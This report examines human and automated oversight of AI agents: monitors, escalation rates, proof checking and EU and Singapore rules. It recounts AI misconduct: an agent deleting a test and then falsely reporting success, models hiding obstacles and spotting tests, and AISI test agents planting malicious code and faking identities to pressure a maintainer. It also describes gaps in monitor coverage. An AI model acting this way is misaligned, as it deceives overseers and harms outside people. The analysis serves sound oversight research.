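Checks on finished work can use more evidence than a monitor that has to decide in seconds. *RADAR at Meta* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a system that sorts finished code changes by risk and approves the safer ones without human review. Changes per developer at Meta had risen by 51% while reviewers' capacity stayed flat, which left a third less review time for each change. RADAR has examined more than 535,000 changes and put over 331,000 of them into use. Reviewing those 331,000 by hand would have taken about 55,000 hours, at ten minutes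 each.

Changes that RADAR approved caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of changes that people reviewed, but RADAR handled the low-risk changes and left the riskier ones to people. The difference in rates therefore doesn't show whether the software reviews better than people do. Sending a random sample of the low-risk changes to human reviewers would allow a fair comparison.

OpenAI also has a monitor that reviews the records of its internal coding agents after they have acted. It reads the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning, and passes only apparent problems to people. According to AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents*, it reviewed tens of millions of runs over about five months and escalated around 1,000 conversations, many of them deliberate tests. None reached the highest severity level. The monitor consistently worked better than relying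 on employees to report problems.

IT Brief UK reports that the monitor did not cover less than 0.1% of OpenAI's traffic, mostly in custom or local setups. If the monitor reviewed 20 million runs, up to 20,000 went unchecked, or up to 20 for every conversation that reached a person. Agents may also be most likely to do something unusual in these setups.

A company can also be wrong about which conversations its software checks. *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filter for biological risks did not run on 133 million conversations with contractors who were giving feedback on its models. Someone had turned off blocking for internal testing, and the same switch turned off the labels that would have alerted reviewers. Anthropic later had a model scan the stored conversations, and people read the 62 that it rated high-risk outside deliberate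 tests. They found no misuse that gave an attacker practical help. Storing the conversations let Anthropic check a year of them afterward with very little human reading, though the result depends on the model having rated them correctly.

Automated log review did worse in a more complicated case. During a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) summarises an independent investigation by Greenblatt and colleagues, from Redwood Research and METR. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts. At two hours each, reading them would take one person more than a year of full-time work, so the investigators used AI models to analyse them. The models repeatedly left out evidence, made errors and sounded too confident. Some of the main findings emerged only after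 OpenAI supplied more complete data.

### How many cases reach a person

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed figures that every leading developer could publish, including how well it oversees its own agents. PyTorchKR's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026) reports Anthropic's figures for August. About 30,000 agents were active at once on the company's most used internal platform. Monitoring coverage was 100%, and the monitors blocked 0.002% of actions. People reviewed about 50 cases a week.

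These figures don't include the number of actions, but a rough estimate shows why people can review so few of them. If each of the 30,000 agents ran around the clock and took an action every 30 seconds, as in the payment job, they would take about 605 million actions a week. The table shows how much human work different escalation rates would create at ten minutes per case.

| Share of actions escalated | Reviews per week | Hours per week | Full-time reviewers |
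|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 million | 1 million | 25,200 |
| 0.1% | 605,000 | 101,000 | 2,520 |
| 0.002% (every block) | 12,100 | 2,020 | 50 |
| 0.000008% (50 a week) | 50 | 8 | 0.2 |

A small escalation rate can still require more reviewers than most companies have employees. Even having one person look at each blocked action would take a team of 50. On these assumptions, Anthropic's staff look at about one block in 240, and the agent or its user deals with the rest.

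The block rate of 0.002% is puzzling because auto mode's false alarm rate, which Anthropic also measured on its own staff's agents, is 0.4%, or 200 times as high. The two figures probably measure different things. The lower one may cover only certain monitors or serious blocks, or it may count as actions the many file reads that never go to auto mode's monitor. No one can compare developers' rates until the developers agree on what counts as an action and a block.

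OpenAI's 1,000 escalations in five months come to about 46 a week, close to Anthropic's 50. The similarity may be a coincidence, but both companies choose their own thresholds, as social media platforms do, and a small team can comfortably review about 50 cases a week. If the number of agents doubles and the threshold stays the same, the number of reviews doubles too. If a company still reports 50 a week after doubling its agents, the agents may have improved, or the company may have raised the threshold.

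Random audits can't settle this question at such low rates. If every block is correct and the monitor misses 17% of harmful actions, about one in 244,000 of all actions is harmful and gets through. An auditor would have to read more than 700,000 random actions to have a 95% chance of finding one. Planted tests take far less work. PyTorchKR says that to verify Anthropic's figures, outsiders would need the detection rate for known misbehaviour and independent attempts to defeat the monitoring. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company with access to its systems and data.

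### Where exact checking replaces reading

People need to read almost none of some work because a program can verify that it is correct. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days under one researcher, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026).

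A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. An agent that makes a mistake gets an error message, and the mistake doesn't enter the finished proof, so the researcher doesn't have to read the steps or trust the agents that wrote them. If 36 agents ran around the clock and the researcher worked ten hours a day, the attention share (the researcher's hours divided by the agents' hours) was about 1.2%.

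Someone still has to judge whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the theorem, and whether the proof relies on any assumption it shouldn't. This is quick for Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The statement fits on one line however long the proof becomes, so the final check takes a fixed amount of attention per task. Planning the proof, dividing it among agents and deciding when to abandon an approach also take judgement, and the amount needed may well grow with the size of the project.

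Most work has no exact statement of everything it must do. The engineer should have a program verify that the online shop never refunds more than a customer paid, but no program can verify that the new refund rules are fair or that they are what the manager wanted. Writing down everything the payment system must do, precisely enough for a machine to check, might take longer than reviewing the code. Exact checks save the most attention when a short requirement covers a lot of work.

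### What monitors miss

Extra monitors, like extra human reviewers, add little if they all miss the same things. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) points out that AI monitors are now the main oversight of agents inside AI companies, and that developers often build them from their own models. Suppose a monitor misses 17% of harmful actions. A second monitor that fails independently would cut the misses to about 3%. But if half of the first monitor's misses are cases that any model from the same family would miss, two monitors from that family still miss about 9%, and adding more can't bring the rate below 8.5%. Another developer's model, an exact rule or a person might catch some of these shared misses.

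monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test specific claims, including that the monitors cover every internal use of agents, that they would detect a rogue agent, and that the monitors themselves deserve trust. Apollo Research has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

Agents' own reports are also unreliable, so they can mislead a supervisor who reads the summary instead of the work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of them. In one session, the agent deleted a test that it couldn't convert, then reported that it had converted the whole set. At that rate, a manager who reads 20 summaries a day would receive a seriously false one every two or three days.

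Newer models don't necessarily report more honestly. In two of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling model Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to fail to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) says extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. The system card, OpenAI's safety report on the model, also says GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested. If a model behaves better in tests than at work, the tests will understate how often someone needs to stop it.

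The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models for the British government, has tracked whether monitoring is getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than expected. A company that set its escalation rate using last year's model may therefore need more human review for this year's, even if the new model makes fewer mistakes.

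### The AI Security Institute's own incident

AISI had a failure of its own in July 2026 while testing seven models on simulated computer networks. It ran 122 tests with internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 actions, across ten of the runs, that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

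The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it. A member of the public, also suspicious, opened the code only inside an isolated environment. Neither worked for AISI or had any duty to supervise its agents.

Nobody at the institute was watching the runs as they happened. Its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Within an hour of the alert, people had stopped every run and isolated the machines. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* reports that the most serious sequence lasted 34.5 hours. Watching it live would have taken one person more than four eight-hour shifts, and there were 121 other runs.

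AISI's investigation found no resulting harm, but the report says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended "on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and hadn't reconsidered it soon enough as models improved. The test conditions were unusual, so the rate of ten runs in 122 can't be used to estimate how often agents would do this at work.

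The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and changed two of the layers described above, tightening control of internet access and adding real-time monitoring of each run. It also changed how it designs tests, since some had led the agent to conclude wrongly that it couldn't succeed within the rules. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), most testing was able to resume around the start of October.

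### What the law requires

The EU's main legal requirement for human oversight is Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help run critical infrastructure. A coding agent that updates a shop's payment software generally isn't considered high-risk.

Article 14 requires providers to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people responsible must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it isn't working properly, and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system safely. They must remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. For systems that identify people remotely by their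 faces or other physical features, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

Other articles require the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and generally to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. These duties provide a legal basis for log review and escalation, but the Act lets companies decide what share of the output people read.

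None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

Singapore's voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations to limit the tools and data an agent can reach, and to require human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as payments and permanent deletions. It also recommends that they check whether their human oversight works, since too many alerts can cause approval fatigue. This advice is close to what Anthropic and OpenAI already do, but it puts more emphasis on testing the human overseers.

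Neither text sets a rule for run length. Article 14 ties oversight to risk and autonomy, and Singapore's approval points depend on the kind of action. This approach makes sense for a single irreversible action, which is as dangerous in the first minute as on the tenth day. But it doesn't settle how much review a company must do when a long run produces thousands of ordinary decisions. Suppose a hiring agent screens 10,000 applications over several days, and one trained employee with the authority to overrule it has 40 hours to oversee the work. If she looks at every application, she has about 14 seconds for each, and Article 14 doesn't specify whether that is enough.
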